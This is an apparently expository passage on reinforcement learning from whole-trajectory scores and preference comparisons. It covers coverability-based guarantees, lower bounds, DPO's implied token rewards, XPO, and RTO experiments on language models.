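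Xie and colleagues prove that the ideal distribution only has to exist; the learner doesn't need to know it. Their result is for GOLF, the optimistic algorithm for per-step rewards that Wang and colleagues combined with P2R. They count a state-action pair as new until the probabilities with which the learner's policies have visited it add up to C_cov·μ_h(s, a). Over all pairs at one step, visits to new pairs add up to at most 2·C_cov, which is 6 in the robot example, however long the learner runs. Once a pair is no longer new, the learner's data contain enough visits to it to reveal a wrong value estimate. GOLF therefore needs about C_cov·H²·log|F|/ε² episodes, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions.

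In offline learning, it was often enough for the data to cover the best policy alone. Xie and colleagues prove that the corresponding condition is not enough for online learning. The condition holds in every environment, because the distribution of the best policy's own visits always covers that policy, so it can't distinguish easy environments from hard ones.

### What the candidate functions must contain

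The learner starts with a class R of candidate reward functions and a class F of candidate value functions. A value function f assigns to each action the total reward from that step onwards, assuming the best actions afterwards. The true one, Q*, satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*_h(s, a) = R*_h(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q*_{h+1}(s′, a′) ],

where R* is the true reward function and s′ is the random next state. Chen and colleagues make two assumptions about the classes:

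- **Realizability** means that R contains R* and F contains Q*, at least approximately.
- **Bellman completeness** means that for every f in F and every R in the reward class, a helper class G contains the function R_h(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of f_{h+1}(s′, a′) ].

Completeness is the more demanding assumption because it also applies to wrong candidates. Every function added to F or R creates more combinations that G must contain.

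The learner needs G because next states are random. After the lift, the robot can still earn 1.0 in the front hall or 0.3 in the corridor, so the value computed from a single ride is either 1.6 or 0.9, and the lift's correct value is the average, 1.25. Even the correct function therefore misses by 0.35 on every ride, which gives it a squared error of about 0.12 per ride. If G contains the correct average, the learner can find this error, the smallest that any function could have achieved, and subtract it.

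### One optimistic choice of values and rewards

In each round, Algorithm 1 of Chen and colleagues chooses a value function f and a reward function R together, by maximizing

λ·f_1(s_1) − L_BE(f; R) − L_RM(R).

The term f_1(s_1) is the total reward that f predicts from the start of the episode. The two losses measure how badly the pair fits the data so far:

- **L_RM(R)**, the reward model loss, adds up the squared differences between the scores R predicts for the recorded trajectories and their actual scores.
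- **L_BE(f; R)**, the Bellman loss, adds up the squared differences between f_h(s, a) and R_h(s, a) + max f_{h+1}(s′, a′) over all recorded steps, minus the smallest sum that functions in G can achieve.

The constant λ, of order H·log N/ε, where N measures the size of the function classes, determines how much misfit the learner accepts for a higher predicted reward. OPAC, the offline algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, penalizes the same two kinds of misfit as Algorithm 1 but is pessimistic rather than optimistic.

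The chosen f determines a policy π, which takes the action with the highest value in each state. The learner then runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows π for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. The reference policy can be as simple as always taking the same action. After T rounds, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random.

### Why each episode switches to a reference policy

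Coverability concerns single states and actions, but a trajectory score only tests sums over whole episodes. The switching episodes connect the two.

Suppose the robot's current policy takes the lift, rings in the front hall and leaves the parcel in the corridor, while the reference policy always leaves the parcel. Among episodes that reach the front hall, those that switch to the reference policy after the first step score 1.0, and those that follow the current policy to the end score 1.6. The difference of 0.6 is exactly what ringing there adds over leaving the parcel.

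In general, let D_h(s, a) be the error of a candidate reward function at step h, and let D̄_h(s) be the average error that would still accumulate if the reference policy took over in state s. If the candidate predicts the scores of the episodes that switch after step h correctly, then

D_1 + … + D_h + D̄_{h+1}(s_{h+1})

must be close to zero. The same holds for episodes that switch one step earlier. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves D_h + D̄_{h+1} − D̄_h, which involves only one step and its next state. Chen and colleagues prove that the average squares of these differences, summed over the steps, are at most four times the summed average squared errors in the scores. Coverability can then limit how often a new policy encounters large differences. When the learner adds the differences over an episode, the D̄ terms cancel and only the error in the policy's total reward remains.

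The switching also prevents a problem from the previous section, where a dataset of only AB and BA episodes couldn't show which action was valuable. An online learner could produce the same data by playing AB in one round and BA in the next. But if the reference policy always picks A, the AB round also contains an AA episode, and its score of 2 or 0 shows which action is valuable.

### The cost of having only scores

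Theorem 1 says that, with high probability, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy after about C_cov·H²·log N/ε² rounds. Each round has H episodes. For function classes with d parameters, log N is roughly d, so the number of episodes is of order

C_cov·d·H³/ε².

This is H times GOLF's bound. With C_cov = 3, ten parameters, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 3 million episodes for trajectory scores and 300,000 for per-step rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra factor is necessary. The factor appears in the proof because every round needs H different kinds of episode.

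If the classes only approximate the true functions to within ε_app, the guaranteed shortfall grows by a term of order C_cov·H²·ε_app. In the example, this term is 300 times the approximation error, so a slightly wrong model could make the guarantee useless. Maximizing the objective is also computationally hard in general, because evaluating the Bellman loss requires a separate minimization over G. For deterministic transitions, Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm that needs neither G nor a reward class. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) studies learners that must reveal little about any one person's data. It draws on the same idea of using a single objective instead of a set of plausible functions.

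### How fitting the reward first can trap the learner

It would seem simpler to fit a reward function to the scores after each episode, use it to fill in the missing per-step rewards, and give the result to GOLF. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this never works. Both actions at the first step earn the same reward and lead to the same state, where the learner picks A or B. There are two candidate reward functions:

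| | First step | A | B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A is the better action. But while the learner has tried only B, both functions predict every score equally well, and the fitting procedure may return the false one.

Each of the four candidate value functions makes its own prediction for the whole episode. The table shows each function's squared error per recorded episode when the learner has tried only B and uses the false rewards as labels.

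| Predicted total | Preferred action | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (correct) | A | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | A | 0.04 |
| 0.59 | B | 0.04 |
| 0.39 | B | 0 |

GOLF discards functions whose errors are too large and follows the most optimistic of the rest. The function that predicts 0.59 fits at least as well as both functions that prefer A. Whenever GOLF keeps either of those, it therefore keeps this one too, and follows it because it predicts the most. If GOLF discards all three, only the last function remains, and it also prefers B. The learner thus picks B in every episode, never collects the score that would expose the false rewards, and loses 0.01 per episode for as long as it runs. (The paper misprints the errors behind the second row, but the argument still holds with the correct values.)

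The example works only if the fitting procedure breaks every tie in favour of the false rewards. If it always returned the true ones, GOLF would eventually switch to A. Algorithm 1 does not depend on how ties are broken. Suppose its reference policy also picks B. The function that predicts 0.59 has an error of 0.04 per episode with either reward function, so after about 4.75λ episodes its accumulated error outweighs its higher prediction. The algorithm then chooses between two pairs that fit perfectly, the true rewards with a predicted total of 0.40 and the false rewards with 0.39. It chooses the pair with the higher prediction and tries A. If the other reward function had been the true one, trying A would have revealed that too.

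The separate method fails because it treats uncertain reward estimates as exact. Efroni and colleagues also fit rewards to scores before planning, but their algorithms account for the remaining uncertainty. A learner can therefore fit the rewards first if it still explores where its estimates are uncertain.

### The version for comparisons

To learn from comparisons, Chen and colleagues change three parts of the algorithm.

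The learner runs a second episode alongside each switching episode, using the reference policy from start to finish, and the judge compares the two. (The paper's pseudocode has both trajectories come from the switching policy, but its text and proof use the reference policy for the second one.)

A logistic loss replaces the squared error on scores. For a predicted difference w = R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻) and an answer y, which is 1 if the judge preferred τ⁺ and 0 otherwise, it is

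L(w, y) = −β·w·y + log(1 + e^(βw)).

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward function assigned to the judge's answer, so it is low for reward functions that made the answers likely.

Finally, the learner maximizes the predicted advantage over the reference policy instead of the predicted total, f_1(s_1). This advantage is f_1(s_1) minus the average reward that the candidate R assigns to the recorded reference trajectories. Without the subtraction, adding a constant to R could raise the predicted total, even though comparisons can't detect the constant. FREEHAND's reference policy solves the reverse of this problem offline.

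Theorem 3 gives the same rate as for scores, about C_cov·H²·log N/ε² rounds, each with H comparisons and 2H episodes. The theorem leaves out a constant that depends on β, the scale for how decisive the judge is. In the proof, the number of rounds is proportional to 4e^(2β)/β².

| β | Chance that the judge prefers a trajectory worth 1 to one worth 0 | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | about 490 |
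| 1 | 73% | about 30 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 3,500 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 19 million |

The factor is smallest at β = 1. A less decisive judge answers almost at random, and a more decisive one gives nearly the same answer whenever the trajectories differ greatly in quality.

Because Chen and colleagues scale the total reward to at most 1, the factor also depends implicitly on episode length. If an episode has ten steps with rewards of up to 1 each, the total can reach 10. For a judge who follows the ordinary logistic curve, dividing all rewards by 10 without changing the judge's answers makes β equal to 10. Comparisons therefore match the rate of scores only if β stays fixed as episodes get longer. The cause is a fixed opponent, as in P2R.

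### Two easy rewards with a hard sum

Theorem 1 is not useful when coverability is very large. With per-step rewards, a learner can sometimes still learn in such environments because the reward function is simple. Theorem 4 shows that this simplicity can be of no help when the learner sees only the sum of the rewards.

The hard problem has two steps, and the learner knows the transitions. At the first step, it picks one of N known directions, each a unit vector in d dimensions. The next state is the direction it picked, and the action at the second step has no effect. One direction, v, is the best choice, but the learner doesn't know which one it is.

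The rewards depend on the overlap x between the chosen direction and v, that is, their inner product. It is 1 if the learner picks v, and at most ⅔ for every other direction. The average rewards are

- first step: ⅓·(max(x − ⅔, 0) + x + 1)
- second step: ⅓·(1 − x)

Both are generalized linear functions, meaning that a fixed curve turns a weighted sum of features into the reward. Neither curve is flat anywhere. The first has a slope of ⅓ for overlaps up to ⅔ and a slope of ⅔ above that, and the second has a slope of −⅓ throughout.

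| Overlap with v | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

With per-step rewards, every choice gives the learner some information about v, because the second reward falls in proportion to the overlap. The learner can therefore estimate v by linear regression without ever picking it. A standard linear bandit algorithm needs about d²/ε² episodes.

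The two terms in x cancel in the sum, leaving ⅔ + ⅓·max(x − ⅔, 0), which is the same for every direction except v. A learner that sees only scores learns from a wrong choice only that it was wrong, so it has to try the directions one by one. This is a bandit problem with one slightly better option among N. About 1.5^(d/2) directions can have overlaps of at most ⅔, so the number of episodes must grow exponentially with d.

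| d | Directions, about 1.5^(d/2) | Per-step bound d²/ε², for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 640 million | 1 million |
| 200 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 million |

*Orders of magnitude, ignoring constants and logarithms.*

At 50 features the formulas don't yet show a gap, but at 100 they differ by a factor of several hundred.

The two terms that cancel don't affect which policy is best, because every policy collects both. But a learner that sees per-step rewards can use these terms to find the best policy.

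### The link to ReLU bandits

ReLU, the function max(x, 0), is a common component of neural networks. A ReLU bandit is a single-choice problem whose reward is ReLU(x − b) for some threshold b, so only the small fraction of options close to v earn any reward. The scores in the hard problem have this form, apart from a constant and a factor of ⅓.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that the eluder dimension of ReLU functions is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R sets the scale of the functions and ε is the required accuracy. This means the learner can still mispredict the value in nearly every new direction. Each of the two rewards alone has an eluder dimension of only about d, so adding two functions with moderate eluder dimensions can produce one whose eluder dimension is exponentially large. This would also affect P2R, whose bound for whole trajectories contains the eluder dimension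 of the summed rewards.

*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that finding the best option in nonlinear bandits can be infeasible, so its goal is instead a local maximum, an option that no small change would improve. This easier goal wouldn't help in a ReLU bandit, because the reward is flat almost everywhere and nearly every bad option is therefore a local maximum.

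### Two ways for a problem to be easy

Theorem 1 and Theorem 4 are compatible because they use different measures of difficulty. In the hard problem, the learner can reach each of the N directions with certainty, so the sum of the highest probabilities is at least N. Coverability is therefore exponentially large, and so is Theorem 1's bound on the number of episodes.

With per-step rewards, either a small environment or a simple reward class can make learning feasible, and a problem can have one without the other. In the camera example, coverability is small, but Xie and colleagues show that measures based on the function class, such as the Bellman–eluder dimension, can be arbitrarily large in problems of this kind. In the hard problem, coverability is large and the function-class measures are small.

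| | Per-step rewards | Trajectory scores |
|---|---|---|
| Low coverability, general rewards | C_cov·d·H²/ε² | C_cov·d·H³/ε² |
| Linear rewards and transitions, any coverability | polynomial in d and H | polynomial in d and H |
| Generalized linear rewards, high coverability | d²/ε² in the hard problem | exponential in d |

Linear rewards avoid the exponential gap because a sum of linear functions is linear. If the linear terms cancel, nothing remains to make one policy better than another, and regression can detect whatever doesn't cancel. Generalized linear rewards are only slightly more flexible, but their linear parts can cancel and leave a nonlinear remainder that the learner can't find.

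Kernel rewards are safe in the same way, since they are linear in a possibly infinite list of features, but they cause other problems. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that a successful method for per-step rewards, which divides the environment into regions, can't work with trajectory feedback. This is probably because a single trajectory crosses many regions and its label doesn't show which of them earned the reward.

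Chen and colleagues describe learning from scores as "almost" statistically equivalent to learning from per-step rewards when coverability is bounded. Coverability depends on the application. A robot that moves between a few rooms has low coverability, even if its camera images are detailed. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so coverability can be as large as the number of possible texts unless the learner restricts itself to a narrow set of policies.

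### Scores and comparisons are equally affected

The exponential gap in Theorem 4 comes entirely from losing per-step feedback. We can see this directly by replacing the numbers in the hard problem with comparisons.

Suppose the judge compares the second steps of two episodes. Their rewards differ by a third of the difference in overlap, so by at most ⅔. The logistic curve is steep over this range, so logistic regression on the answers can estimate v from a number of comparisons polynomial in d. If the judge compares whole trajectories instead, any two that don't include v have the same total, so the answer is a fair coin toss and the learner has to search through the directions, at best two at a time. Even when one of the trajectories includes v, the judge prefers it only 53% of the time.

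| | Per-step feedback | Whole-trajectory feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | polynomial in d | exponential in d |
| Comparisons | polynomial in d | exponential in d |

A newer lower bound looks similar but has a different cause. Liu and colleagues prove that learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels for long segments can be exponentially hard, even with linear rewards and transitions. In their problem, the learner has to identify an unknown plus or minus sign for every feature but one. The remaining feature adds the same positive reward to every step. Over a long segment, this common reward pushes the total onto the flat part of the logistic curve, where the signs hardly affect the labels.

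This exponential factor depends on the length of the segment, not the number of features, and numeric labels would remove it. Comparing two segments of equal length would also help, because the common reward cancels in the difference. Neither change would help in Chen and colleagues' hard problem, where the only remedy is to divide the trajectory into its two steps.

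## Token-level rewards implied by preferences over whole responses

Text is the hardest kind of trajectory to divide into separately labelled steps, so language models mostly learn from comparisons of whole responses. A model trained this way still has an implied reward for every token it writes. These rewards depend partly on convention, because many different sets of token rewards fit the same comparisons.

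### Writing as a decision problem

A language model writes in tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding the token to the text gives the next state with certainty, and a special token ends the episode. The language model is the policy, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The judge compares two complete responses to the same prompt, and the choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, with each response scored by the sum of its token rewards.

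Much of the literature instead treats the whole response as a single action, as in a bandit with an enormous number of options. The judge answers the same question either way, so the data are the same.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and only three responses are possible, each with three tokens. "It is 56" has a reward of 2, "Not sure, sorry" has 1, and "It is 54" has 0.

### The telescoping identity

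Let Q be the true value function from the previous section, written there as Q*, and let V(s) be the largest Q(s, a) over all actions. With deterministic transitions, the Bellman equation has only one next state to consider, so

Q(s_h, a_h) = r(s_h, a_h) + V(s_{h+1}).

Solving for the reward and adding up the steps gives

r(τ) = Σ [Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1})],

where V is zero after the last step. The values telescope if we group them by state instead:

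r(τ) = V(s_1) + Σ [Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_h)].

The term in brackets is the advantage of an action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the example, V(s_1) is 2, and all three tokens of "It is 56" have an advantage of zero. Writing "54" instead of "56" has an advantage of -2, and starting with "Not" has an advantage of -1, so the identity gives the correct rewards of 2, 0 and 1.

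With random transitions, the identity holds only on average. For the parcel robot, it gives 1.25 for every lift delivery in which the robot then acts optimally, but the actual reward is either 1.6 or 0.9.

### A value function that predicts scores

Chen and colleagues use the identity to simplify their general algorithm for trajectory scores. With deterministic transitions, the learner needs no separate reward functions, because a value function f is enough to predict the score of any trajectory:

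R_f(τ) = Σ [f(s_h, a_h) − max over a′ of f(s_{h+1}, a′)].

In each round, their Algorithm 2 chooses the f that maximizes λ times its predicted total f(s_1), minus its squared errors in predicting the recorded scores. The learner then runs one episode, always taking the action with the highest f, and records the episode's score.

The correct value function now predicts every score exactly, apart from noise in the scores, so the learner no longer needs the completeness assumption or the helper class, which dealt with random next states. The only remaining assumption is that one of the candidates is at least approximately the correct value function.

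The algorithm also needs no episodes that switch to a reference policy. When the learner always takes the action with the highest f, the terms of R_f(τ) cancel and leave f(s_1), the prediction that made the learner choose f. The score of a single episode therefore tests that prediction. Because the algorithm favours high predictions, f(s_1) is usually about as high as the true optimum or higher. If the score matches f(s_1), the policy is close to optimal. If the score is lower, the error counts against f in later rounds, and coverability limits how often new errors can appear.

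According to Theorem 2, the algorithm needs on the order of C_cov·d·H⁴/ε² episodes for function classes with d parameters. This guarantee is weaker than the general algorithm's, whose bound contains H³ instead of H⁴. In the previous section's example with C_cov = 3 and ten steps, the extra factor of H raises the number of episodes from 3 million to 30 million. If the starting state varies, the bound for Algorithm 2 also uses an average of C_cov over starting states, which is at least as large as the original coefficient. However, approximation errors matter less, because the bound multiplies them by C_cov·H instead of C_cov·H², or by 30 instead of 300 in the example.

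Algorithm 2 learns from numeric scores. Chen and colleagues' version for comparisons extends the general algorithm and keeps the completeness assumption.

### The reward inside a trained model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies a similar identity to comparisons. Developers usually don't maximize a learned reward alone, because a model can exploit its mistakes. They also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, typically the model before preference training. The goal is to maximize the average of

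r(τ) − β·log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)).

Here β is the strength of the penalty. (In earlier sections, the same letter described how decisive the judge is.) The penalty turns the maximum in the definition of V into a soft maximum:

V(s) = β·log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/β), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

and s′ is the next state. The optimal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Taking logarithms gives the main equation of Rafailov and colleagues:

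β·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The left-hand side requires only the token probabilities of the two models. Over a whole response, the values on the right telescope, and the sum is r(τ) − V(s_1). Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so V(s_1) cancels. The judge therefore prefers τ⁺ to τ⁻ with probability

σ(β·log(π*(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺)) − β·log(π*(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻))).

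DPO substitutes the model being trained for π* and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The log-ratio replaces a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality. For every token reward function, some policy has log-ratios that produce the same comparison probabilities and the same optimal policy, provided the compared responses share a prompt and are complete.

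*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that during training, when the model is not yet optimal, a response's log-ratio also contains the sum of the model's Bellman errors, one for each token. These errors can cancel on the recorded responses, so a model may fit all its training comparisons and still have wrong values for individual tokens.

Random transitions cause a different problem: they add a term that depends on luck, such as the lift happening to lead to the front hall. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) gives this term as the difference between the average value of the next state and the value of the state that actually followed, summed over the steps. A language model that uses a search engine may face the same problem, because it doesn't control the search results. Rafailov and colleagues suggest DPO for such agents, but their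 derivation doesn't cover random results.

### Which token earned the reward?

The table shows four ways to divide the example's rewards among the tokens. For the last column, β is 1, and the reference model starts with "It" or "Not" equally often and continues "It is" with "56" or "54" equally often.

| Token | All on the last token | Another division | Optimal advantage | Implied by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
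| It | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| is | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 56 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 54 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1.43 |
| Not | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.24 |
| sure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sorry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total: It is 56** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.76 |
| **Total: It is 54** | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.24 |
| **Total: Not sure, sorry** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.24 |

The totals in the last two columns are lower by a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons. All four columns therefore predict the same answers from the judge, so no number of comparisons can determine whether the wrong token "54" is worth 0, −1, −2 or −1.43.

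All four also lead to the same best policy, as long as the learner adds up the rewards over the whole response. In the second column of rewards, "Not" has a higher reward than "It", although the best response starts with "It", so a learner that picked each token by its own reward would choose the wrong first token.

We can construct more such columns by assigning any number Φ(s) to each unfinished text s and adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every token. These additions sum to a constant over a whole response. This method is called potential-based reward shaping, and in DPO's log-ratio, V serves as Φ.

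For text, this construction produces every possible alternative. Suppose two token reward functions give response totals that differ only by a constant. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so we can define Φ of a text as the sum of the differences between the two functions along that sequence. The difference at each token is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the example, the comparisons determine two differences between the three responses, which leaves five of the seven token rewards undetermined.

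The ten-step example in the section on credit assignment had less ambiguity because all 1,024 trajectories drew on the same 20 rewards. In text, the same token after two different beginnings counts as two different state-action pairs, and one number can be chosen freely for every unfinished text. A neural network can narrow the choice by treating similar tokens in similar contexts alike, but this adds an assumption about the rewards.

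DPO yields a single set of token rewards because a model's token probabilities must add up to 1 in every state. Each implied reward is therefore an advantage, measured with the soft value V. It measures how much a token improves or worsens the text's prospects compared with what the reference model would typically write next. If the reference model already continued "It is" with "56" nine times in ten, the implied reward of "56" would fall from 0.57 to 0.09, even though preferences were unchanged.

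A token can have a negative implied reward even if people don't dislike it. The implied reward, averaged over the tokens the reference model would choose, is zero where the trained model matches the reference and negative where they differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training. Developers commonly train the reference model on those same responses first, so DPO has to lower their log-ratios on average.

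Rafailov and colleagues also examined the implied rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained to summarize Reddit posts. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The implied rewards changed mainly at the incorrect tokens. One would expect this of an advantage, which falls where a text goes wrong, but they present it only as a qualitative observation.

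### Adding exploration to DPO

DPO can learn only from the responses in its dataset. An online version samples new pairs from the current model and has the judge compare them, but it may still never try a good response to which the reference model gives very low probability. Xie and colleagues prove this for a single choice between two options. For small β and a suitable reference model, online DPO can stay at least ⅛ below the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01.

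Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), changes little in the algorithm. In each round, the current model writes one response and the reference model another, and the judge compares them. XPO then minimizes the DPO loss plus

α·Σ log π(τ̃), summed over the reference model's responses τ̃ so far.

The extra term makes the model less likely to repeat what the reference model writes, and it is also a form of optimism. By the telescoping identity, the log-ratio of a response corresponds to r(τ̃) − V(s_1), so lowering the log-ratio without changing the response's reward means raising V(s_1). The model then acts as if a better response exists. The term λ·f(s_1) has the same purpose in Chen and colleagues' algorithm.

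With high probability, XPO comes within ε of the best penalized reward after about

(V_max + R_max)²·e^(4·R_max)·C_cov·log|Π|/ε²

rounds, up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the range of total rewards, V_max limits the size of the log-ratios multiplied by β, and |Π| is the number of candidate models. The candidates must include the optimal one, and transitions must be deterministic, though the learner doesn't need to know them. Unlike many earlier guarantees, this one doesn't require the reference model to produce good responses with reasonable probability.

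Xie and colleagues summarize the result as C_cov·log|Π|/ε², which leaves out the exponential factor. The same factor appears in Jia and colleagues' bound for recorded comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues later avoided it for single responses with their moving-opponent method.

C_cov also has a stricter meaning here, because it measures how well one distribution can cover whole trajectories. This makes no difference for text. Without restrictions on the candidate models, C_cov can reach about 10⁴⁷⁰ for 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000. The guarantee also assumes that XPO finds the exact minimum of its objective, which is non-convex and probably harder to minimize for small β.

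Jia and colleagues prove a guarantee for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset that depends only on per-step coverage. This guarantee is better than earlier ones in settings such as a robot that can reach the same state by several routes. It is no better for text, because per-step and per-trajectory coverage are the same there.

### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also study a way to obtain step rewards without an optimal policy. Take any policy μ. Its advantage A^μ(s, a) is the average total reward from taking a in s and then following μ, minus the average from following μ straight away. They prove that if the learner uses A^μ as its reward, the value of every policy π becomes

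J(π) − J(μ),

where J is a policy's value under the true rewards. Since J(μ) is a constant, the best policy stays the same. This works even if μ is poor and transitions are random, because the luck averages out.

Some developers use Q^μ, the average total without the subtraction, as a step reward. Jia and colleagues show that this can fail. In their example, the learner first goes left or right and receives no reward for that step. It then chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 if it went left, or between ⅔ and ½ if it went right. The policy μ goes left, and it would take the worse action on either side.

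| Route, followed by the better action | True reward | Sum of Q^μ | Sum of A^μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |

With Q^μ as the reward, the learner goes right and loses ⅓. The Q-value of going right already includes the ½ that μ would earn there, so the learner counts the reward there twice. Subtracting μ's value in each state removes the double counting.

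The learner still has to plan ahead. At the first step, going right has an advantage of 0.5 and going left has 0, so choosing the action with the larger advantage would lead to the same mistake. The learner can safely judge each step on its own only if the advantages are those of an optimal policy.

Theorem 6 allows for errors in the estimated advantages. Suppose their mean squared error is ε_stat on some distribution of states and actions, and the learner finds a policy within ε_alg of the best one for the estimated rewards. Its shortfall in true reward is then at most

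2H·√(C·ε_stat) + ε_alg,

where C measures how well that distribution covers every possible policy. (The paper prints ε_stat outside the square root, which doesn't fit its definition as a squared error.) With ten steps, C = 4 and a typical error of 0.01 per step, the first term is 0.4, a large loss if the total reward is at most 1. For text, covering every possible policy means covering every possible response, so C can be astronomically large.

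The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the transitions, which is true for text. The learner can then estimate an advantage by letting μ complete the same unfinished text many times and averaging the final scores. If the score is success or failure, the average over 100 completions has a standard error of at most 0.05. These additional labelled completions provide information about individual steps that a fixed set of comparisons between finished responses doesn't.

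### Does thinking in tokens make learning easier?

Zhong and colleagues claim that modeling a response token by token, rather than as a single action, greatly reduces the number of responses a learner needs. They define a token's reward as the logarithm of the probability that a strong language model gives it, and the learner has to find that model's most likely response. With A possible tokens and H steps, they say that a learner who sees only the total reward needs A^H responses. If the model gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ), a learner who sees token rewards needs only A^(ξ+1), or A^H if that is smaller. With A = H = 10 and ξ = 2, the first learner needs 10 billion responses and the second needs 1,000.

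The token-level learner needs fewer trials because a text's probability never rises as the text gets longer. Once the beginning of a response has a probability below A^(−ξ), the learner can rule out every response with that beginning.

The proof seems to be missing a factor of H, because such a beginning can end at any of the H steps. For example, if the strong model always writes the same response, then ξ = 0 and the formula gives 10 trials, but the learner can need 90 because it may have to try nine wrong tokens at each of ten positions. With the extra factor, the earlier figure of 1,000 becomes 10,000, which is still far below 10 billion.

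The more serious problem is that the learner in the token-level case sees the exact reward of every token in every response it tries, which comparisons of whole responses don't supply. The proposition therefore shows the value of more detailed feedback, much like the combination lock in the section on fixed datasets. If people only compare whole responses, the learner has the same information whether it treats a response as one action or as a hundred.

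This applies to reinforced token optimization (RTO), the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues propose, which estimates token rewards from comparisons of whole responses. Its guarantee, for rewards that are linear in known features, contains no exponential advantage. The error bound sums an uncertainty term for each token the best policy generates. If every token in every context has its own reward, this sum cannot shrink to zero, however many comparisons the learner collects, because the comparisons don't determine how to divide the credit between "It" and "is". FREEHAND, the offline algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, avoids this problem by measuring only the uncertainty in the difference between two policies' total rewards.

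## Training language models with recovered token rewards

The ambiguity of token rewards is harmless in theory, because every way of dividing a response's total reward among its tokens leads to the same best policy. But real training may never reach that policy, and the division can change how fast a model improves and where it stops improving. Token rewards could therefore reduce the number of labels developers need, reduce the number of training steps, or produce a better final model.

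Many of the experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes responses, while a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come at each point in the unfinished text. PPO makes a token more likely if the rewards that follow exceed the critic's estimate. Usually, a reward model trained on comparisons scores the finished response, and the language model receives the whole score at the last token.

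This makes early tokens depend heavily on the critic. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the influence of a reward the critic didn't expect shrinks by 5% for every token it travels back. At 100 tokens before the reward, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of that influence remains. Until the critic can tell good beginnings from bad ones, early tokens get almost no feedback.

### Log-ratios as token rewards

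RTO, Zhong and colleagues' algorithm, first trains one model on the comparisons with DPO and a small reward model on the same comparisons. The model in training then writes responses to a batch of prompts, and each token earns

β₁·log(π_dpo/π_ref) − β₂·log(π/π_ref).

The first term is the reward implied by the DPO model, and the second is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The last token also receives the small reward model's score for the whole response, which discourages extremely long or short answers. PPO updates the model with these rewards, and the cycle repeats.

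They tested RTO on Llama-3-8B with comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of annotated model responses. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The win rates are corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO, one score at the last token | 19.5% | 16.2% |
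| RTO, a reward at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO's rewards, moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO's rewards, all moved to the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| Reward model's total, with DPO rewards used only for shaping | 27.5% | 19.2% |

A given response gets the same total reward under RTO and the two versions below it, so only the timing of the rewards differs. Moving all the rewards to the last token lowered the score by 6 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other.

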